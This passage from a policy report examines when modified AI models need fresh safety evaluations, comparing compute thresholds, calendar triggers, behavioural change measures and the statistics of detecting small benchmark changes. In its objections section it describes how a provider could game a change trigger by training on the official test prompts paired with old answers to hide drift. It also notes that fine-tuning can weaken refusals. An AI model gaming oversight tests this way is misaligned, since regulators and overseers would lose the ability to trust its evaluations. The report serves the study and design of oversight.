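Heim and Koessler go further and recommend counting only pre-training compute, for three reasons. The scaling laws that justify compute thresholds relate performance to pre-training compute, so there is no empirical basis for adding other kinds. Fine-tuning also adds little to the total, usually about 1 per cent of pre-training compute. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, apart from a small robotics model at around 200 per cent. Finally, developers and their customers fine-tune the same model so many times that measuring, reporting and re-testing every version would be extremely burdensome.

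They want evaluators to account for post-training by fine-tuning and otherwise enhancing the pre-trained model during the original tests. If those tests are thorough, minor variants should not need separate tests. Developers would repeat the evaluation periodically and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new model family.

The paper dates from 2024, and the second reason is much weaker now because reinforcement learning has grown too much for post-training to be treated as negligible. The first reason is weaker too, since researchers have now fitted scaling curves to reinforcement learning. The third still holds. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, which is more than any regulator could examine.

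The proposal depends heavily on how good the original elicitation was. Testers can imitate only the fine-tuning methods they know about, not one invented a year later, and they will probably spend less on eliciting one dangerous skill than a determined modifier would. Periodic re-testing is meant to catch what the original tests missed. To work as a trigger, though, the proposal has to put a number on "periodically" and define "new model family" in a way that doesn't depend on what the developer calls its product.

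### Effective compute and the calendar

Leading developers set numerical triggers for compute and elapsed time in the safety frameworks they published in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic set its trigger at a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI used a twofold increase in effective compute. All three companies have since replaced those versions, so these numbers are examples of how such triggers work and may not reflect current practice.

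Effective compute accounts for better methods as well as larger training runs. If a new algorithm needs half as many operations as the old one to reach the same performance, a run of 10^25 operations with the new algorithm has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 relative to the old algorithm. This would meet a trigger set at a twofold increase in effective compute, even if the previous model was trained with the same number of operations using the old algorithm.

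Heim and Koessler say the raw compute used in notable training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, and without better algorithms, successive models would meet a twofold trigger every six months, a fourfold trigger every year and a sixfold trigger about every fifteen and a half months. Better algorithms would shorten these intervals.

If the developer also converts post-training gains into effective compute, the trigger becomes far more sensitive than the one-third rule. On Larch's virology curve, a twofold increase in compute corresponds to a gain of 2.4 points, a fourfold increase to 4.8 and a sixfold increase to 6.2. The biology fine-tune added 8 points, so it would exceed all three thresholds, whatever share of the original compute it used.

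Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Someone has to test the model and compare the result with a reliable curve, so the trigger is no longer known in advance, cheap to measure or easy for an outsider to verify. Differences of 2 to 6 points are also smaller than the margins of error on some virology tests. A curve covering many subjects would be more stable, but it could hide a narrow gain like Larch's.

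Even the strictest of these triggers could fail for a model close to the danger limit. Alder, which is 2 points below the limit, could gain 2.3 points and cross it without meeting a twofold trigger.

A calendar trigger requires no measurement. More importantly, it also covers progress outside the model. If someone publishes a better prompting technique or a more capable agent program, a user can do more harm with an old snapshot even though its weights have not changed. A count of training compute will not reflect this increase, but repeating the test after six months might reveal it, provided that the testers use the new techniques.

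Calendar triggers don't account for how much a model has changed. A six-month trigger could require an expensive evaluation of an almost unchanged product, or leave a heavily modified one in use for months without any tests. Reinforcement learning can transform a model within a few weeks, so a regulator can't infer much from the date of the last evaluation about whether its results still apply. A calendar trigger makes sense as an upper limit on how old a result may be.

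### Large effects below the line

The table compares some modifications with the one-third threshold, using estimates from earlier in the report. The third column shows how many times more compute each modification would have needed to reach the threshold.

| Modification | Approximate share of original training compute | Factor short of one-third | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, trained to use a web browser | 0.01% | 3,300 | Compute-equivalent gain over 13 on answering questions |
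| Reinforcement learning on MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1% | 33 | From 58.4 to 72.6 on long software tasks |
| Reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | 9 | From 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on competition maths |
| Minerva, trained on scientific papers | 10% | 3.3 | Compute-equivalent gain of about 5 on science |
| Reasoning training for models such as o1 | Under 20% | At least 1.7 | Compute-equivalent gain of around 10 on science and maths |

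The rule would not have applied to most of these changes, because the models' own developers made them. But a downstream modifier who repeated any of them on someone else's model would stay below the threshold. Adding a search engine to Larch involves no training, so it would not count toward the threshold.

The one-third figure is based on the assumption that large changes in behaviour need large amounts of compute. That is reasonable if the worry is that someone will build a substantially new general-purpose model on top of an old one, with nobody responsible for it. It is a poor assumption for dangerous capabilities, which may depend on a narrow skill, and a worse one for safeguards, which a small amount of training can weaken.

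Distillation creates a further gap because a student model can gain abilities that its teacher needed an enormous amount of compute to acquire, yet the European Commission does not require the student's developer to count the compute used to train the teacher. The developer must count the compute used to generate the teacher's examples if they are not publicly accessible, but that amount may be small. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less training compute. They recommend that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about a factor of ten.

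Another problem is that the guidelines apply the compute threshold to "the modification" and give no rule for adding up a series of modifications. Thirty-four fine-tunes at 1 per cent each would together exceed the threshold of a third of the original compute. It is also unclear what happens when one company modifies a model, a second modifies the result, and neither uses enough compute to become a provider.

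### How certain is the count?

Compute is easier to agree on than a benchmark score, but people can still disagree about what to count. The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. For systemic-risk models, the count should cover all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training data that the developer later discarded. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. For other models, the count includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights.

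In reinforcement learning, it matters a great deal whether the total includes the compute used to generate the model's attempts as well as the compute used to update its weights. Including both would roughly double the total for Xiaomi's run, if spending is a fair guide to compute. Developers are allowed to leave out the compute used to train a separate grading model, but the Commission's list of exclusions does not mention the compute used to run one.

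The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. Suppose a modifier reports using 8 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune the 3 × 10^25 model, a ratio of 27 per cent. If both figures could be off by 30 per cent, the true ratio could be anywhere from 14 to 50 per cent, which might be well under the threshold or well over it. In practice this affects very few modifiers, since a fine-tune that falls short by a factor of 33 does so under any reasonable way of counting.

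### A lower line for new general capabilities

Pistillo and Villalobos want fine-tuning to count toward compute thresholds once it is large enough to produce new general capabilities. They are concerned that a developer could avoid crossing a regulatory threshold by taking an existing model just below it and fine-tuning that model heavily on general data. The result might be as capable as a model trained from scratch above the threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted.

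They propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". For the model in the worked example, this puts the line at 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the Commission's 10^25. Sixteen fine-tunes of 1 per cent each would together cross it. They would also like reporting duties to apply at that point, perhaps by adapting the AI Act's existing two-week notice requirement. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 instead set a fixed line of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. A fixed line is simpler, but it becomes a smaller share of the original compute as models grow.

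The 15 per cent comes from a scaling law for pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that measurements of a model's loss vary by about 1 per cent, so an improvement has to be around 2 per cent before anyone can be confident that it is real. Under the scaling law, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The necessary increase in compute is therefore

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

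or 14.4 per cent, which they round up. They call this the minimum detectable change.

The calculation treats a unit of fine-tuning as equivalent to a unit of further pre-training. This is a fair approximation for disguised retraining on general data, the case it was designed for, but not for reinforcement learning or training on carefully chosen examples. A detectable fall in average loss is also different from a new capability. The paper mentions an exception, a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of pre-training compute.

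A lower compute threshold helps with accumulated changes and large retraining runs, but most of the modifications in the table would still fall below it. Lowering it enough to cover them all would mean examining thousands of harmless fine-tunes for every dangerous one. A modification that crosses the threshold has probably changed the model enough to justify new tests, but staying below it is not enough reason to skip them.

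Modifiers also know the subject of their training data in advance, whether they plan to train Larch on biology papers or use reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. A trigger based on subject would be nearly as easy to apply as one based on compute, and it would catch some of the small modifications that matter most. It would miss the customer-service fine-tune, though, because the modifier couldn't tell from those harmless conversations that training on them would weaken Larch's refusals.

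## Triggers set on measured behaviour

The compute used for a fine-tune and the subject of its training data are only indirect evidence of how it changed the model. Running the same tests on the old and new versions and comparing the results is more direct. This could show that the customer-service fine-tune weakened Larch's refusals, as long as the tests included harmful requests.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe several ways to measure such a change. Their study is one of six by outside experts that the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) announced in October 2025. The Commission had already adopted the one-third rule for compute by then, and the study does not represent its position. The researchers ask when a modified model becomes a new model under the AI Act. This is a different question from when it needs new safety tests, but both depend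 on how much the model's behaviour has changed. The researchers deliberately leave aside whether a modification creates a systemic risk.

### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile lists a model's estimated ability levels in several broad domains. Pacchiardi and colleagues would estimate these levels with ADeLe, a collection of questions from existing benchmarks. Each question is rated for how much it demands of various mental abilities and kinds of knowledge. According to Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the first version has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with 18 ratings per question on a scale from 0 to "5+". A model's level in a domain depends on the share of questions it gets right at each difficulty.

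In a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reduced 14 mental abilities to four domains to make testing less demanding. Pacchiardi and colleagues use the same four and expect to lose only a little sensitivity. A developer that had already tested its model in these domains to establish whether it counts as general-purpose could reuse the results.

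There are two obvious ways to turn a pair of profiles into one number. The total distance, or L1, adds up the changes in all the domains, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. The largest single change, or L∞, takes only the biggest of them. If O₁ to O₄ are the original model's levels and A₁ to A₄ the modified model's, then

L1 = |A₁ − O₁| + |A₂ − O₂| + |A₃ − O₃| + |A₄ − O₄|

L∞ = the largest of those four differences

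The table compares two invented updates.

| Domain | Narrow update | Broad update |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and search | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Comprehension and compositional expression | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Total distance (L1) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With a limit of 1.0 on L1, both updates meet the trigger. With a limit of 0.5 on L∞, only the narrow one does.

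Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it reflects changes in every domain and because successive changes add up. If one update raises reasoning by 0.3 and the next raises comprehension by 0.2, L1 from the original is 0.5, the sum of the two steps, while L∞ is only 0.3. L1 from the original equals the sum of the steps only if the updates affect different domains or push each domain in the same direction. If reasoning rises by 0.4 and then falls by 0.4, the steps add up to 0.8, but L1 from the original is 0.

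This property is less useful than it seems. A tester who still has the original model can measure the total distance directly. A tester who has only a log of the individual steps can add them up under either measure to get an upper limit on the total distance, because a series of steps can't move a model further than their combined length.

L1 also works badly when the danger is in one domain. Suppose skill at hacking depends mainly on reasoning, and an update raises reasoning by 0.9 and changes nothing else. Its L1 is 0.9, under the limit of 1.0, so the update doesn't trigger a re-test. The broad update does, although it changed no single ability much. Lowering the L1 limit to 0.5 would catch the reasoning update, but also any update that moved all four domains by a little more than 0.125 each.

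The researchers accept that their preferred measure, L1, will miss narrow changes. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks, so in their view a model that has improved at only a few of them is not a new model. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a model is legally new, but not whether it needs new safety tests, because a narrow gain may be what makes it dangerous. They also point out that L∞ is useful for checking that no single capability has changed too much. A regulator could use L1 for the legal question and L∞ for re-testing.

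Even L∞ would probably miss Larch's biology fine-tune, because none of the four domains covers biology and the profile might hardly change. A safety trigger needs a profile that includes the dangerous skills themselves, such as virology and hacking.

Neither measure distinguishes gains from losses, so a model that has unlearned how to grow viruses could be as distant from the original as one that has become better at it. A capability profile also excludes refusals. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile but leave the details to future work.

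### Comparing answers one by one

Two models can have the same profile and still give different answers to many individual questions. Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, measures how often two models choose the same answer, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To find the observed agreement, testers give both models the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability each model assigns to each option. They multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each question, and average the totals over all questions.

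The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has k options, and the models give the correct one average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

For two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. If their observed agreement is 0.85, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and −1 means complete disagreement. The raw figure of 85 per cent overstates the models' similarity because it includes chance agreement. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, whereas some older measures count them as agreement because both models are wrong.

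CAPA can pick up narrow changes if testers choose a benchmark in the right domain, but it measures how much two models' answers differ, not whether the change is dangerous. Suppose Larch's virology test has 100 four-option questions, and the biology fine-tune corrects eight wrong answers and changes nothing else. Counting only the chosen answers, CAPA between the two versions is 0.89. Another fine-tune corrects ten wrong answers but makes ten right answers wrong, so the score stays at 38 per cent and CAPA is 0.73. A trigger based on CAPA would be more likely to fire after the second fine-tune, although it made Larch no better at virology.

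Testers who use probabilities will also find it hard to decide what value of CAPA should count as "unchanged". A model might give the right option a probability of 80 per cent on every four-option question and split the rest evenly among the wrong ones. Compared with itself, this model would have an observed agreement of 0.653, which equals the expected agreement, so its CAPA would be 0. Real models would score higher because their confidence varies between questions, but testers should still compare the reference version with itself before setting a limit.

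Pacchiardi and colleagues cite some evidence that CAPA reflects a meaningful similarity between models. In earlier experiments, a model graded another model's answers more generously when their CAPA was high, and gained less from training on the other's annotations. These results do not show that a low CAPA after fine-tuning is a sign of danger. CAPA was also less predictive when the researchers had only the chosen answers, which are often all an outside tester can get. An extension covers questions without fixed options, but its inventors had not tested it.

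### Predicting the change from cheaper measurements

Running a large battery of tests on every modified model would be slow. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose a protocol for finding out whether cheaper measurements, or proxies, can predict how far a model's profile will move:

1. List the quantities that describe a type of modification.
2. Design experiments that vary them systematically.
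3. Carry out the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the difference between each model's original and modified profiles.
5. If the quantities predict that difference well enough, convert a limit on the profile into a limit on the proxy.

For quantisation, they suggest rounding the weights of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits with different rounding schemes, and running ADeLe on each result. If rounding to 4 bits reliably moved profiles beyond the limit and rounding to 6 bits did not, a regulator could require new tests only for the 4-bit versions.

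No single proxy covers every modification. The researchers list cost, compute, and the amount and variety of data as possible proxies for fine-tuning, distillation and unlearning. For quantisation they list only one proxy, which is how coarsely the developer rounds the weights. They advise regulators to start with the few methods that account for most modified models, such as LoRA, distillation and quantisation.

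The study reports no results from the protocol. Fine-tuning will probably be harder to predict than quantisation, because its effect depends on what the training examples contain. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, fine-tuned a small, half-billion-parameter model on incorrect medical advice. They gave it 93 prompts describing medical emergencies and counted how often it recommended urgent care. The original model did so 29 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning, the rate fell by more than 10 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.6 to 29 points). As a control, they fine-tuned the original model on correct advice with the same LoRA settings, and the rate did not change significantly. The two fine-tunes differed only in the quality of the advice, which the proxies for cost, compute or quantity of data would not reflect.

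Developers could also work out in advance how far a model could change. Under the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices, a change does not count as substantial if the provider planned it and covered it in the original assessment. A general-purpose model could get similar treatment if its developer could prove a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning would change its behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for proving this and doubt that one will appear soon.

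At best, the protocol could translate a limit on the profile into a limit on a proxy, and the study sets no limit on the profile. The researchers argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so policymakers should choose the limit. They also lacked data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible limit. The limit must be above zero, because an unchanged model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next.

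### Which version to compare with

Small changes can add up unnoticed, as they did over Larch's four updates, so a behavioural trigger also has to specify which version to compare with. Suppose a developer makes ten updates, each of which moves the profile by 0.3 in the same direction, and the limit on L1 is 1.0. If testers compare each version with the one before it, all ten pass, even though the model ends up 3.0 away from the last fully evaluated version.

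If the developer compares each version with that fully evaluated version, the fourth update meets the trigger at 1.2. They then run a full evaluation, and the fourth version becomes the new reference. The same happens at the eighth update, so ten updates lead to two full evaluations, compared with none under the first method and ten if every update required one.

Some published definitions compare a model with its previous version. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change from the previous version that exceeds a chosen limit. In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 85, 90 and 20 per cent of emergencies. With a limit of 10 percentage points, only the drop from 90 to 20 is a shift. A decline of 7 points per update would never count as one. This comparison suits their aim of explaining what a particular intervention did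 to a model, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether old safety results still apply.

A developer can unintentionally return to comparing neighbouring versions if it runs a quick check after each update and treats every version that passes as the new reference. Small changes will then accumulate unnoticed. Only a full evaluation should reset the reference. The developer also has to keep the reference version runnable, so that testers can rerun both it and the current version when they improve a test or add questions.

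### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose a trigger system for models that companies run on their own servers. They are concerned about updates that noticeably change how a system behaves without the provider announcing them. Existing rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change, but seldom define these terms by how much the behaviour has changed. Abraham and Bucknall would replace such terms with three triggers:

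| Trigger | What meets it | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a dangerous capability that was absent before | Full re-evaluation, and possibly a review of the model's legal classification |
| Drift | A large enough change in the answers to a big, fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
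| Component | A change to the system's standing instructions, filters, information sources, tools, tokenizer, computing budget per answer, or the rules that decide which model handles a request | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

The drift trigger is for changes that are noticeable but not obviously dangerous. Testers could convert the model's answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) and check whether the overall pattern has changed, or count how often the model still follows a required format. The component trigger needs no measurement, since the provider knows when it has changed a filter or added a tool.

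The system would handle the changes to Larch's weights fairly well. The biology fine-tune would lead to a full re-evaluation if the gain in virology exceeded the limit. The customer-service fine-tune would also lead to one, because the capability trigger covers refusals as well as benchmark scores. A capability profile would miss the large drop in refusals.

Switching off Larch's filter is a less clear case. The provider would at least have to disclose it, because it is a component change. Whether the provider also had to re-evaluate would depend on how testers ran the safety prompts, since the change would affect results for the whole system but not for the bare model. The same applies to adding the search engine and code runner. Testing the whole system makes more sense if the trigger is to reflect the risk to the public.

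The proposal also does not specify how often providers must run the tests that would reveal a capability change. A provider that never ran them would not find out that it had met the trigger. One solution would be to use the triggers that are easier to check to prompt the tests that take more work. Adding a tool or detecting a large drift in answers would then require a short capability check as well as a log entry.

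Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours matter most. They recommend legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith for research or auditing, since many providers' terms restrict benchmarking. They have not yet worked out how the system would apply to models with published weights, which anyone can modify without the developer's knowledge.

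### Which downstream modifiers should have to test?

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) look for criteria that would identify the few downstream modifiers who might raise the risk to an unacceptable level. There are thousands of modifiers, from individuals to multinationals, and most do nothing dangerous. A good criterion should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to manipulate and not cover too many modifiers. The table lists some of the criteria that Williams and colleagues compare.

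| Criterion | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or number of employees | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| Compute used for the modification | Fairly easy to measure | Misses cheap changes, such as a small fine-tune that removes safeguards |
| Subject of the training data | Targets some of the riskier fine-tunes | Weapons-related biology is hard to separate from ordinary biology |
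| Changes to safety features | Fairly good indicator of some risks | Does not reflect how large the changes are |
| Improvement in capability | Probably a good indicator of some risks | Requires testing, and only after the modification |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Reduces the improvement to one number | Hard to measure and interpret, and known only after the modification |

Criteria that are easy to measure tend to predict risk poorly, while better criteria often require the tests they are meant to limit. The case for a trigger based on the subject of the training data is also weaker because biological data is difficult to classify. A fine-tune on a general collection of biology papers, for example, is harder to classify than one on virus genomes.

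Because no criterion is good enough alone, Williams and colleagues sketch a combination. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either significantly altered its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly, or had another reason to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks relevant to high-risk domains, or the use of a lot of compute. They suggest initially setting the compute threshold as high as 10 per cent of the one that brings original models under regulation.

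A modifier that met these conditions would have to register with the authorities and describe what it had changed and why. It would also have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken measures to reduce it. It could do this by showing that the original developer's safety case still held. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Showing that the existing case still held could be much cheaper than a complete evaluation if the original developer had included a buffer for likely modifications and told modifiers how far they could go before exceeding it.

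The word "knowingly" leaves a gap, because the company that fine-tuned Larch for customer service weakened the refusals by accident and so would probably have no duties. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that modifiers can damage safeguards without realising it. A short test of refusals for anyone who fine-tunes a regulated model would help close the gap at little cost.

They do not recommend imposing these duties immediately. They found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm caused by modified models, possibly because it is hard to prove that the modification was responsible. They would start with voluntary guidance, require original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments, and regulate modifiers directly only if harm continued. In the meantime, records of who supplied each model and who received it could help an investigator trace a chain of modifications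 back to the last fully tested version, even if several companies had each made a small change. EU food law requires businesses to have this information about their products.

### Objections to behavioural triggers

Testing behaviour costs more than counting compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the testing to be "moderately burdensome" unless good proxies emerge. Williams and colleagues worry that the burden would fall hardest on start-ups, which might leave the market or ignore the rules. They also note that many developers already run general benchmarks that could serve as a first check. A Joint Research Centre study of safety benchmarks recommends saving the expensive safety evaluations for models that exceed a capability threshold or that people will use in high-risk areas.

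Other industries also keep costs down by matching the scrutiny to the change. Williams and colleagues describe how makers of medicines in the EU and the UK can make minor changes after notifying the regulator, but need approval before making major ones. A company that modifies a certified aircraft has to show that the whole aircraft is still safe, and an extensive redesign may need a new certificate. Abraham and Bucknall cite the same industries as evidence that such rules are compatible with technical progress. The comparison is imperfect, because an engineer can often tell from a design whether a change to an aircraft is minor. The effects of fine-tuning may be unknown until someone tests the model, so even sorting changes to AI models into minor and major requires some measurement.

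Williams and colleagues also list as a disadvantage that nobody can assess a change in capability until after the modification. A developer can still test the new version before releasing it, so the delay is a problem mainly if the model is dangerous during training or internal use, or if someone steals it before the tests are complete. In those cases, triggers based on quantities known in advance, such as compute, still help.

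Another objection is that providers will train to the test. Abraham and Bucknall concede that any threshold encourages this, since a provider can optimise its model for the official prompts while its behaviour changes elsewhere. With a change trigger, a provider could include the official prompts in its training data, paired with the old version's answers, so that the model would appear not to have drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. New prompts can measure change only if testers can also run them on the reference version, which is another reason to keep that version available.

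Finally, any numerical limit is somewhat arbitrary. Pacchiardi and colleagues, like Abraham and Bucknall, leave the choice of number to society. Williams and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking whether a modifier has reason to believe that the risk is unacceptable. This standard needs updating less often as techniques improve, but it leaves modifiers less certain whether the rules apply to them.

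A change threshold is least arbitrary when the test measures a dangerous skill directly, because the margin below the danger limit, such as Larch's 12 points, then caps the threshold. An L1 threshold of 1.0 has no such basis, because the total change across four broad domains does not measure how close a model is to being able to help someone grow a virus.

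## How small a change benchmarks can detect

A change threshold of five points is only useful if testers can tell a five-point change from chance variation. Scores vary partly because a benchmark contains a few hundred of the many questions its makers could have asked, and a different selection would give a somewhat different score. Most models also generate text partly at random, so the same version may get a question right on one run and wrong on another.

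The standard error measures how far a result typically strays from the true value for these reasons. If a model gets 60 per cent of 200 questions right, the standard error is about 3.5 points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 53 to 67 per cent. If testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true value.

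### Comparing answers question by question

Suppose testers give the same 200 questions to a reference version and a fine-tuned one. The new version gets 14 questions right that the old one got wrong (7 per cent) and 6 wrong that the old one got right (3 per cent), so the score rises by 4 points. If u is the share of questions newly right, w the share newly wrong and n the number of questions, the standard error of the gain is

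√[(u + w − (u − w)²) / n] = √[(0.10 − 0.0016) / 200] ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. It includes zero, so the gain could be luck.

Testers often compare the two overall scores instead, as if each version had answered its own set of questions. At about 60 per cent accuracy on 200 questions, this gives a standard error of √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 4.9 points. This overstates the uncertainty because an easy set of questions raises both scores together and hardly affects the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question.

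| | Question by question | As independent scores |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gain | 2.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | −0.3 to 8.3 | −5.6 to 13.6 |
| Minimum detectable change with 200 questions | 6.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Questions needed to detect a 4-point gain | About 480 | About 2,350 |

The last two rows assume 80 per cent power, meaning that the test would detect a true change of that size four times out of five. The minimum detectable change is then 2.8 standard errors, the definition used in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026). With 200 questions, a true gain of 4 points would reach statistical significance 44 per cent of the time. Halving the minimum detectable change takes four times as many questions. A regulator who worries more about missing a dangerous change than about false alarms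 might ask for 95 per cent power, which raises the minimum for 200 questions from 6.2 points to 8.

If the trigger for re-evaluation is a measured gain of five points, a model with a true gain of exactly five points will fall below it about half the time, however long the test is. To catch such gains 95 per cent of the time with 200 questions, testers would have to lower the trigger to about 1.4 points. A version with no true gain, but with 10 per cent of its answers changed, would then reach the trigger more than a quarter of the time.

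The precision of a comparison depends on how many answers changed in either direction. Larch's fine-tune on biology papers raised its score on a 100-question virology test by eight points. If it corrected eight answers and changed nothing else, the 95 per cent interval is 2.7 to 13.3 points, which is good evidence of a real gain. If it corrected 14 answers and got 6 wrong that had been right, the interval is −0.6 to 16.6 points. Testers need the model's answers to each question from before and after the fine-tune to know which happened.

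When a model's accuracy changes only slightly, the set of questions it answers correctly often changes much more. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 combinations of model and task. The share of questions that only one version answered correctly was typically about five times the net difference in accuracy. The two versions had identical scores in 145 of the combinations, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

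Some of this turnover comes from the model's randomness. Kaplan cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed with their own previous answers roughly 3 to 7 per cent of the time. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. For HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a question-by-question comparison at about 4 points without averaging and 1 or 2 points with it. Averaging can't remove the error that comes from having only 164 problems.

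### Why "no significant difference" is not "no change"

A developer who uses a ten-question test will find no significant difference after almost any fine-tune. If a rule requires a new safety evaluation only when the developer finds a significant change, the developer has an incentive to use a small test.

An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the change is small. The testers first declare a margin, the largest change they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the change and conclude that the versions are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. They use 90 per cent because the procedure combines two tests at the 5 per cent level, one for a change above the margin and one for a change below it. A small test gives a wide interval, so the developer cannot pass by collecting too little evidence.

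Suppose the margin is two points either way, 10 per cent of answers change, and gains and losses cancel exactly. The 90 per cent interval then extends 1.645 × √(0.10/n) either side of zero, which fits within the margin if n is about 680. That is the minimum, because a net difference of even one question would push the interval outside the margin. Two versions with no true difference would tie exactly only about one time in 20.

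Singh's formula for planning an equivalence test gives about 1,550 questions for a stated power of 80 per cent. However, the formula accounts for only one end of the margin, and the confidence interval can extend past either end. With 1,550 questions, two versions with no true difference would therefore pass about 60 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent takes about 2,140 questions.

For a dangerous capability, only an increase matters, so only the upper end of the interval needs checking. Alder, with a margin of two points below its danger limit, would need about 1,550 questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing that a harmless fine-tune had not raised its score to the limit. Larch, with a margin of 12 points, would need 43 by the same formula. But pairing does not reduce the uncertainty in the margin itself. If the reference version scored 38 per cent on 100 questions, its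 true score on such questions could be anywhere from about 28 to 48 per cent, so the margin could be as small as two points.

The number of questions needed to establish a given margin depends more on how often the two models differ than on how hard the questions are. Compressed models typically differed from their originals on 14 per cent of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but on only 4.8 per cent in GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. MMLU therefore needs about three times as many questions to establish the same margin.

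Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was practically as good as the original. None came with either a numerical margin declared in advance or the individual answers a reader would need to check the claim. The published evidence was therefore not enough to establish the claims, though they may still be true.

Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), shows that equivalence tests are practical. With a margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale, it found that two small models compressed to 4 bits were indistinguishable from their full-precision versions in every domain tested. At 3 bits, quality fell by an amount that depended on the model and the domain.

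A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on a set of puzzles in English and Korean. Four models had significant differences, but none exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the declared margin of 10. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether two translations are about equally hard, but it would be useless for Alder.

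### Running twenty tests at once

A thorough re-test covers many skills, and each added test increases the chance of a false alarm. At the 5 per cent significance level, an unchanged model has a one-in-20 chance of appearing changed on any one test. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The same calculation applies when a developer uses one test to check each of 20 harmless updates.

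Kaplan measured the false-alarm rate directly by asking each of 40 configurations, most of them fine-tuned models, the same questions about self-interested behaviour twice. Nothing had changed between the two rounds, but the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Without a repeat test like this, testers can't tell whether their error bars are realistic.

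The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result must be significant at the 0.25 per cent level. Detecting the 4-point gain from the worked example with 80 per cent power would then take about 920 questions per test instead of 480.

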